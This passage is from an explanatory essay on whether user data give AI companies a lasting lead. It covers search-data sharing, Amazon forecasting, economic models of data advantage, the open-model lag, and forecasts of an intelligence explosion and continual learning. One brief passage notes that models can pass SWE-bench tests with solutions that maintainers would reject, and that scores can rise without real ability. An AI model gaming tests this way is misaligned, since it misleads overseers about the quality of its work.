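The appeals could still change this. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, while the Justice Department and the states want it to order the lower court to consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. If sharing goes ahead, it will be a much larger test than the Cliqz experiment, because competitors can retrain their algorithms and users can switch.

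### Amazon and Chinese face recognition

More customers don't always provide the data that a system needs. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) examined two ways in which the data behind Amazon's weekly sales forecasts grow: longer sales histories for each product and more products in each category. Forecasts for a product improved as its own history lengthened, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Adding products to a category mostly made no difference.

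A company that sells twice as many kinds of kettle as another has twice as many records, but it doesn't forecast each kettle's sales any better. A company that has sold a kettle for three years does have an advantage over a newcomer, but that advantage comes with time, and a newcomer of any size can get most of it in a few years. The result may not apply to methods that transfer more of what they learn from one product to another.

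Data can be more useful when they carry over to a new task. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied Chinese face-recognition companies that won contracts with local police. Some police forces had far more surveillance cameras than others, so their contracts gave companies much more video to train on. Companies with these contracts later released substantially more commercial software than companies whose contracts provided less video.

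Comparing two kinds of police contract helps to rule out the possibility that the effect came from the money and prestige that any government contract brings. But the study counted software products and did not measure their accuracy, and the extra data came from the state, not from customers attracted by better software. The study is good evidence that data from one use can help with another, but it provides little evidence about whether a usage loop sustains itself.

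### When data protect a leader

Economists have also asked when a newcomer can overcome a leader's data advantage. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning within a user. Google Maps learns across users when it combines many drivers' movements to predict traffic for everyone, while a Nest thermostat learns within a user when it adjusts to one household's habits.

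In their model, two companies compete on price, and customers value each product more as its maker learns, up to some ceiling. A newcomer with little data may sell below cost because winning customers now will improve its product later. What matters is therefore the value of learning over time, with later years counting for less:

(1−δ)·(f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …)

Here f(N) is what learning adds to the product's value after N years of sales, and δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before. The formula gives the weighted average of this added value for a company that wins every year from now on. The newcomer wins if its product is better in other respects by at least the gap between the leader's average and the newcomer's.

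In the table's invented examples, the leader has already learned everything it can, which adds $10 a year to what each customer would pay. The newcomer starts with no data and learns at a steady rate until it reaches its own limit.

| Newcomer's learning | δ | Newcomer's average | Advantage it needs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches $10 in ten years | 0.9 | $5.86 | $4.14 |
| Reaches $10 in two years | 0.9 | $8.55 | $1.45 |
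| Reaches $10 in ten years | 0.99 | $9.47 | $0.53 |
| Reaches $20 in twenty years | 0.99 | $18.03 | None; it can be $8.03 worse |

Having more data protects the leader much less if additional data soon brings little improvement, as happened with popular searches at Cliqz. Patient investors also help newcomers, and a company with a better way of learning can win despite starting with no data. That last result matters in machine learning because a new method can raise the best performance a system can reach.

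These results assume that the newcomer can pay to attract early customers. Hagiu and Wright point out that if both products have to be free, users who lose nothing by switching will choose whichever is better today. The newcomer in the first row would then need an advantage of $10 instead of $4.14. This may help explain why markets for free services such as search are hard to enter.

Learning within a user helps the leader keep existing customers, because anyone who switches has to teach a new system from scratch. In the model, the same company wins under either kind of learning, but it earns less when learning is within users. Customers know that staying will make it harder to leave later, so the company has to offer them a better deal now. This learning also doesn't help new customers, since a million more households don't make one household's thermostat any better. It therefore can't drive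 the growth model above.

Combining both kinds can create a stronger lock-in. If switching means losing a personalised service, people want the product they expect others to choose, because it will improve fastest. Expectations alone can then keep an established company ahead. Hagiu and Wright suggest that this applies to Google's search engine, even though trying Bing is free. But in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, they judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as everyone wanting the telephone system that their friends use.

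Forced data sharing can also hurt customers in their model. A newcomer that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to offer low prices to win customers in the meantime. Sharing never reduces total welfare in the model, but customers can lose more from this weaker competition than they gain later. This can happen only when the newcomer's product is already good enough to compete hard without the data.

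Other economists are more worried about lasting dominance. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data make it cheaper for a company to improve its product. If a small competitor invents something better, the leader can imitate it quickly and at lower cost. In the model, investors foresee this and don't fund the competitor, so the leader keeps its users but has little reason to improve, and progress slows. The disagreement is partly about whether a newcomer can stay ahead long enough to gather its own data.

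### How far open models trail

The most popular chatbots have far more users than most of their competitors, so a strong usage loop should keep widening their lead. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

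The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, and Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below the five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

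The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests to measure how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it. Open models trailed by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. The gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

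| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter definition |
| Public tests | 4–6 |
| Private tests | 8–10 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |

The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The larger gap on private tests suggests that developers of open models train more closely to the public tests. Part of the gap may come from how the private tests are run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside companies, whose software can make the models perform slightly worse. Two of the private collections also give developers of closed models some access to the questions, which would exaggerate their lead.

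### Copying a leader's data through its outputs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes the short lag to copying, in which a developer trains its own model on a leading model's answers. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $75,000 at $15 per million tokens. The leader may have spent far more on experts and computation to make those answers good.

A developer that trains on a leading model's outputs can benefit from the leader's user records without seeing them. For example, a coding model can learn from millions of deleted suggestions which edits programmers dislike, and its new suggestions will reflect that. A competitor that trains on those new suggestions can learn to make similar ones. This makes the feedback loop a weaker source of lasting advantage, since the leader pays to collect the data and a competitor gets much of the benefit a few months later.

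However, a competitor can copy only models that the leader has released, and it has to know what to ask them. The leader can see from its records which unusual problems people have, while a competitor has to guess. A competitor also can't copy what a system has learned about one customer's files and habits. Copying should therefore work best for common skills and worst for rare or private ones, where user data also seem to be most valuable.

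Competitors can also catch up by improving their methods. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, as saying that most improvements in pretraining data came from learning which datasets work and how to filter them. A competitor with that knowledge could apply it to the same public web pages without copying anyone's model. Greenblatt also thinks RL environments improved mainly because developers learned what to build and used AI systems to help build them.

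More efficient training is at least part of the explanation. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8×10^24 operations in training and scored 148.2 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with perhaps 6.6×10^25 operations, or 11 times as many. Ho's best guess was that better software cuts the computation needed tenfold a year, which would account for a factor of about three over six months. Copying could explain some of the rest, as could Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score, error in the estimate for GPT-5, or faster progress in software.

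Developers can also buy similar data from the same suppliers. None of these explanations requires the followers to have as many users as the leader.

The lag is evidence against a very strong usage loop in general-purpose language models, since the leaders have not pulled away quickly. These models learn mostly from web text and purchased tasks, so a company with poor user data can still catch up. *How far behind are open models* speculates, however, that closed developers get better feedback on real work from their business customers, and that their lead on such work is larger than any test shows. The lag is weaker evidence about narrow systems such as coding assistants and search engines, because these depend more directly on what their own users do, and a competitor can't download the record of what those users rejected.

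## What data limits imply for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters also use the availability of data to predict how soon AI systems will gain new abilities. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge in 2016, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed an early rule that breakthroughs depend more on new datasets than on new algorithms. He counted how many years before each of six famous advances the main algorithm had been published and the main dataset had become available.

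| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's image classification, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari program, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages depend heavily on how he dated the algorithms and datasets. He dated each algorithm from its first publication, although the breakthrough used a later variant. But he dated Watson's documents from their last update, in 2010. Wikipedia was one of the main sources, and if he had dated the documents from its start in 2001, that gap would be ten years instead of one. The choice matters even more for the Protein Data Bank, which opened about 50 years before AlphaFold's success. Biologists were still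 adding structures when DeepMind trained the system, so the gap falls to nothing if it is measured from the latest additions.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because a list of successes leaves out the datasets that produced no breakthrough. It therefore can't show how likely a new dataset is to produce one within three years. Researchers also tend to recognise a breakthrough by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and nobody can get a record score before the benchmark exists. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that this habit helped deep learning become the dominant approach and discouraged research that did not fit the benchmarks.

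A breakthrough that needs several ingredients will come soon after the last one arrives, and Wissner-Gross left out hardware. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* points out that the strength of DeepMind's Go program varied with the hardware it ran on. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) found that the logarithm of the error on ImageNet improved roughly steadily from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012, when deep learning arrived. The contest's photographs were available before the jump, so they can't explain its timing. The six cases make it plausible that missing data can delay a known method, but they are a poor basis for predicting dates.

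### Three forecasts

Many forecasters expect AI systems that do AI research to build better successors, which would build better ones still, in an accelerating process called an intelligence explosion. The current debate is whether such systems would still have to wait for outside data.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that this process would not quickly produce a system that is good at everything. He starts from the claim that a system gets good at most things only by practising them. The web contains programmers' actual work, but for tasks such as raising money or negotiating, it mostly has advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make today's coding models, and he thinks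 developers now face the same situation with most other tasks.

Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help because there is nothing to learn from. He also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. AI researchers shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated election campaign resembled a real one, so they would improve test scores without improving the ability itself. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He also borrows an argument from the economists Hayek and Mises that some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until they choose. He concludes that broad ability has to wait until companies deploy AI throughout the economy. An AI company could instead build its own factories and record the workers, but that would also be slow and expensive.

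Reed concludes too quickly that a system with no records of a job can't learn it. A new employee usually has no records of the job either, but relies on related experience and improves over the first few weeks. The conclusion therefore depends on how well a system's skills transfer and how much practice it needs once it starts work.

Forethought makes the opposite forecast in its September 2026 essay. It divides the future into three phases: developers automate AI research, the automated researchers rapidly improve AI software, and the resulting systems learn the rest of the economy's jobs. It accepts that data limits might significantly delay the first phase, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement. In the second phase, it expects the AI researchers to find a learning method that needs about as little data as a person does, or less.

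The third phase would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce 333 years of experience per job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

At 40 hours a week, those recordings come to about 680,000 hours. That is only about a third more than the half a million hours Generalist AI collected to teach robots simple tasks such as folding boxes, so the plan depends on finding the better learning method first. Something that happens once in a 30-year career would appear about 11 times, but the recordings could miss seasonal work. Accountants recorded from May to August, for example, might never prepare a tax return before a spring deadline. Four months of recording also can't show whether a decision turned out well two years later.

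Patel expects developers to keep adding common tasks one at a time, while work that differs from the training data remains difficult for models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether dots on a slide were a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that a model could easily learn that. Patel answers that training a model for each small task and each laboratory's way of preparing slides would not be worthwhile. A person picks up hundreds of such tasks without special training.

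Patel also infers that developers don't expect models to learn on the job soon, since they pay for models to practice with particular spreadsheet programs and websites and would otherwise have little reason to do so. He accepts that the inference is weaker for common tools, because teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which expresses doubt that an intelligence explosion is close, similarly describes developers as working through tests one by one.

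### Whether learning has become more efficient

Forethought's plan depends on a large improvement in sample efficiency, but past progress gives little reason to expect one. Reed cites evidence that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, six years of new training recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The optimal amount of text grows with the square root of computation, so this is equivalent to reducing the text needed by a factor of about 1.9. At this rate, closing the 50,000-fold gap in sample efficiency between models and people would take about a century.

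That projection is probably too pessimistic, because developers had little reason to economise on text while it was nearly free. When Kim and colleagues tried to make the most of a small dataset, they found methods that helped as much as having about five times more data. Part of the 50,000-fold gap also exists because a model learns many more subjects. The slow progress so far is therefore weak evidence about what a determined search would find, but it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold improvement soon.

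Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) distinguishes between two ways to improve training data. Writing a better web filter is like other research, because it produces a small amount of code that any later training run can use. Buying demonstrations or hand-built tasks is more like buying computers, because it takes money and labour each time. A forecaster who extends the past trend in "algorithmic progress" into an intelligence explosion should leave out improvements from such purchases, unless AI systems can make equally good data themselves.

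Nobody knows how much of the gains in software come from data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch's Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on poor evidence and propose experiments to isolate data's contribution.

Some readers of *The data black hole at the center of AI* thought it was circular to rely on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. One replied that an inefficient system could still find the answer through a very large search. Evolution offers some support for this, because it produced human learning without being able to learn as people do. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so a researcher who needs thousands of examples to develop it may always be behind. Forethought expects the first automated researchers to make up for this weakness with constant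 testing and far more computation.

### Whether a learning method would transfer

Forethought distinguishes a trained network, which generalises poorly, from the method that trained it, which may work much more widely. The AlphaZero method produced systems that mastered both chess and Go. Transformers, which researchers developed for text, also work for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savannah, but can use it to learn string theory. Forethought concludes that a method developed on coding and mathematics would probably work on physical and social tasks too.

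These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in a new field, but most don't show that it can do so with little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games for each board game, and transformers need hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings to control robots. Atari is a closer test because EfficientZero V2 was designed to learn from little data, but its efficiency did not transfer well to games with few rewards.

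Human learning is efficient across very different fields, but it evolved in a physical and social world, and people later applied it to mathematics. Forethought's plan goes the other way, from digital tasks to physical ones. Forethought suggests testing each new method on unfamiliar digital tasks, such as accounting software and online games, and on a few physical tasks. These tests would make an unexpected failure less likely, and they would give researchers the real problems for comparing methods that Reed claims they would lack. AI companies can pay for some real-world tests without deploying their systems everywhere.

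Social tasks are harder to test this way because the result depends on people, who may react differently to an AI system than to a person. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* sets two requirements for synthetic data that also apply here. Each example must be realistic, and the collection must contain different situations in realistic proportions. Each simulated negotiation could seem convincing even if customers across the collection accept far too often.

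Reed's argument about unknown preferences also applies to human entrepreneurs, who run businesses even though they can't know what customers want before offering it. An AI system could need fewer rounds if it offered 1,000 versions of a product at once, but it would still have to wait for customers to decide in each round.

### Making data better than people can

Developers have improved data partly by extracting more of what people already know. Forethought cites an OpenAI project that reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for training. This approach is limited by what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that people can readily supply. Once AI systems are better than the best bankers, hiring bankers will no longer help, so the systems will have to make better examples themselves.

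One way to get more training data is to let a model think for a long time, then train it to give the improved answer immediately. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from 25 attempts will be right 85% of the time, and the model can train on those answers. But if it always gets the same 40% of questions wrong, the majority answer will be right only 60% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistakes.

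Reinforcement learning can also exceed the ceiling, since a person can often write a test for a problem that nobody can solve. The quality of the test then limits progress. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. A model could score higher on such a test without writing more code that maintainers would accept.

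The ceiling should therefore matter least where a proof checker or the rules of a game can confirm an answer, and most in work such as legal advice. It may also matter less than Forethought's basic account suggests, because if data quality gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level, past rates of progress already include some of the slowdown.

### The cost of new ideas

Another reason Forethought expects a slowdown is what it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations, answers and programs about them. If automated researchers invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it, so they may use it less skilfully than they use transformers.

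They could write the explanations themselves cheaply. At $15 per million tokens, a million explanations of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. Finding out what is true would cost much more. If 10,000 of the explanations each needed a $1,000 training experiment, the experiments would cost $10 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the tax will depend mostly on the price of experiments.

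Like AI systems, people are at a disadvantage with a new technique, because nobody has ten years' experience with it. Forethought notes that an AI system could read everything about the technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once. The decline of Stack Overflow may be an early test of how much a shortage of data about new inventions hinders models, since programmers now publish fewer questions and answers about new software. Models can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading its documentation, which suggests that the disadvantage is small for minor inventions, but a replacement for the transformer would be a much larger invention.

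Forethought argues that neither delays from data problems nor the human-quality ceiling would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose one stage of an intelligence explosion would have taken four months and the next stage one month. If data problems make every stage take 50% longer, the stages take six months and six weeks, so the second is still faster. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the total time.

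This argument holds only if the handicap stays roughly constant. In the example, the handicap would have to grow more than fourfold between stages to stop the acceleration. But if each stage would otherwise take 90% as long as the one before, growth of just over 11% per stage would be enough. The handicap might grow if each new technique were harder to test, or shrink as the systems became better learners. The argument is therefore much more reliable for an explosion that would otherwise be very fast than for one that would barely accelerate.

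### Whether companies will share their records

Even an efficient learner needs some records of the work, and many of those records belong to companies that fear sharing them would help competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to offer enough money to persuade them to share, since a system trained on the records could earn far more across the economy than the records earn for one company. It also suggests exclusive arrangements, in which a model trained on a company's records works only for that company. This protects the company's advantage, but the model learns more slowly than it would from pooled records.

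Bargaining can fail even when everyone could gain. In one of Forethought's examples, three suppliers of sandwich ingredients each make $1 a year. If all three sell their records, the industry will make $9. If only two sell, it will make $5, but the third will take $4 of that because its records are now scarce. The two sellers will share the remaining $1, half of what they made together before. An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, so each would rather hold out for $4. A contract that took effect only if all three signed would remove this incentive, because a company that refused would still make $1.

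Reed thinks the owners of such data have more power than they realise. He also thinks AI companies may enter some industries themselves instead of negotiating. Forethought acknowledges that executives may prefer to keep control, employees may resist recording their own replacements, and customers' data may need legal protection. It is optimistic mainly because companies that refuse could lose business to a rival that agrees. That competitive pressure would be weak in hospitals, government offices and monopolies, so Forethought's forecast of a year applies to only part of the economy.

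### Copies that learn on the job

Some forecasters expect deployment itself to speed up progress. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that current models are seriously limited because they don't keep learning from their work. He compared instructing them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better notes for the next student. He thought that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped.

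But Patel expected a dramatic change once models could learn on the job. Copies working throughout the economy could combine what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job. He thought this could make the system superhuman fairly quickly, even without better algorithms. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

By December 2025, he had become more cautious about the speed. He expected developers to release a partial form of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment, within a year, but thought the human level might take another five to ten years. He did not expect the first company to pull far ahead, because competitors would copy each advance. He also expected diminishing returns from the combined experience. A Dwarkesh Podcast reader quoted his view that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot,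 while the millionth might see almost nothing new, and replied that many jobs have a long tail of unusual problems.

Running more copies of an AI system can add a lot of useful data or very little, depending on how rare the problems are. If each copy encounters a certain problem once in 1,000 years of work, a thousand copies will encounter it about once a year and a million copies about three times a day, so the last 999,000 copies add little useful data about that problem. If the problem is a thousand times rarer, it takes all million copies to encounter it about once a year.

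Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, expected continual learning much sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028. His reply appears in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo reasoned that AI systems better than the best programmers would speed up research, so an advance due in 2032 at the normal pace would come in the same year as those systems. In AI 2027, developers retrain a model on workplace data every week and later every day.

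Cursor can already update its coding agent several times a day, so frequent updates are realistic for at least one narrow system. But the gains it reported were small, and its model still doesn't learn each programmer's habits the way a colleague would. Pooling data is also harder across companies than within one product, because business contracts usually exclude customers' records from shared training.

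Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reply Mowshowitz also quotes, shares Patel's rough dates but thinks people and machines differ in degree. In his view, people notice when something went well and adjust, which reinforcement learning can imitate. Current systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Mowshowitz argues that Patel also underestimates how long companies spend training people and how much they could already do with better tools and examples. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major obstacle, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

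They disagree partly about when an AI system will be able to do someone's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts and requesting missing invoices. In 2025, two Anthropic researchers predicted this would be possible by the end of 2026, while Patel gave even odds for 2028. Patel pointed out that a system might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and that there were few recordings of people using computers. Mowshowitz replied that nearly every part of the job is common and quick to check. If he is right, the long delay before the final result should hardly matter.

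### What this means for narrow systems

Reed, Forethought and Patel mostly write about general ability, but their arguments have implications for systems that do one kind of work.

| Type of task | Reed | Forethought | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback, public records, such as coding | Fast progress now | Fast progress now | Fast progress now |
| Quick feedback, private records, such as insurance claims | Waits for deployment with the owners of the records | Months, once owners agree to share | Fast if many companies do it the same way |
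| Slow feedback, few records, such as managing an orchard | Years of real practice | Faster only if the new learner needs fewer rounds | Slow until systems learn on the job |

The forecasts differ most where records are private or missing. A better learning method would help most where the number of samples is the main limit. The code-completion tool in the earlier invented example needed ten days to collect its samples. A thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would cut this to about 14 minutes, less than the time the tool spends waiting for feedback. The irrigation program would still take ten years if it needed ten harvests in sequence. A method that needed only one harvest would take a year, but no method could get feedback from a new harvest sooner than that. Forethought's estimate of a year is therefore plausible for processing insurance claims but not for orchards, unless old records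 contain the answers.

Progress by late 2026 broadly fits this pattern. Coding has both public records and quick tests. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that METR's measure of the length of task AI systems could complete rose from about 6 hours in 2025 to about 12 in early 2026. In May, METR put a later model at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests can measure. Import AI adds that much of AI research consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and starting experiments. Forethought's first phase therefore looks closer, though choosing which experiments to run is a different skill.

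Progress in mathematics has been at least as fast. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by experts. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, though on an earlier version of the problems. Mathematics has less public text than programming and few users who provide feedback, so this is evidence that progress outside coding doesn't always need wide deployment, although mathematical answers are unusually easy to check.

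The evidence on office work is more mixed. GPT-5.2 compared well with professionals in tests made up of separate assignments with clear instructions, but these tests leave out much of what Patel considers difficult, such as learning a manager's preferences over six months. The results also can't be used to decide between his forecast and Forethought's, because developers have been buying examples of office tasks.

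Robots remain furthest behind. By Generalist AI's own figures, its robots do several simple tasks reliably, but there is no comparable record of a robot doing whatever a household needs. Still, Generalist AI's robots learned mostly from recordings of people, which suggests that developers can gather some physical experience before deploying robots widely. Waymo's gradual expansion from one mapped area to the next fits Reed's forecast better.

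All three forecasts imply that AI should advance sooner in coding than in robotics, so that ordering does little to decide between them. A better test would be a job for which developers had bought no examples. If a system became competent at it after watching one person for a few weeks, Forethought's plan would look much more realistic. If every new job still needed its own tasks and graders, that would support Patel's view.
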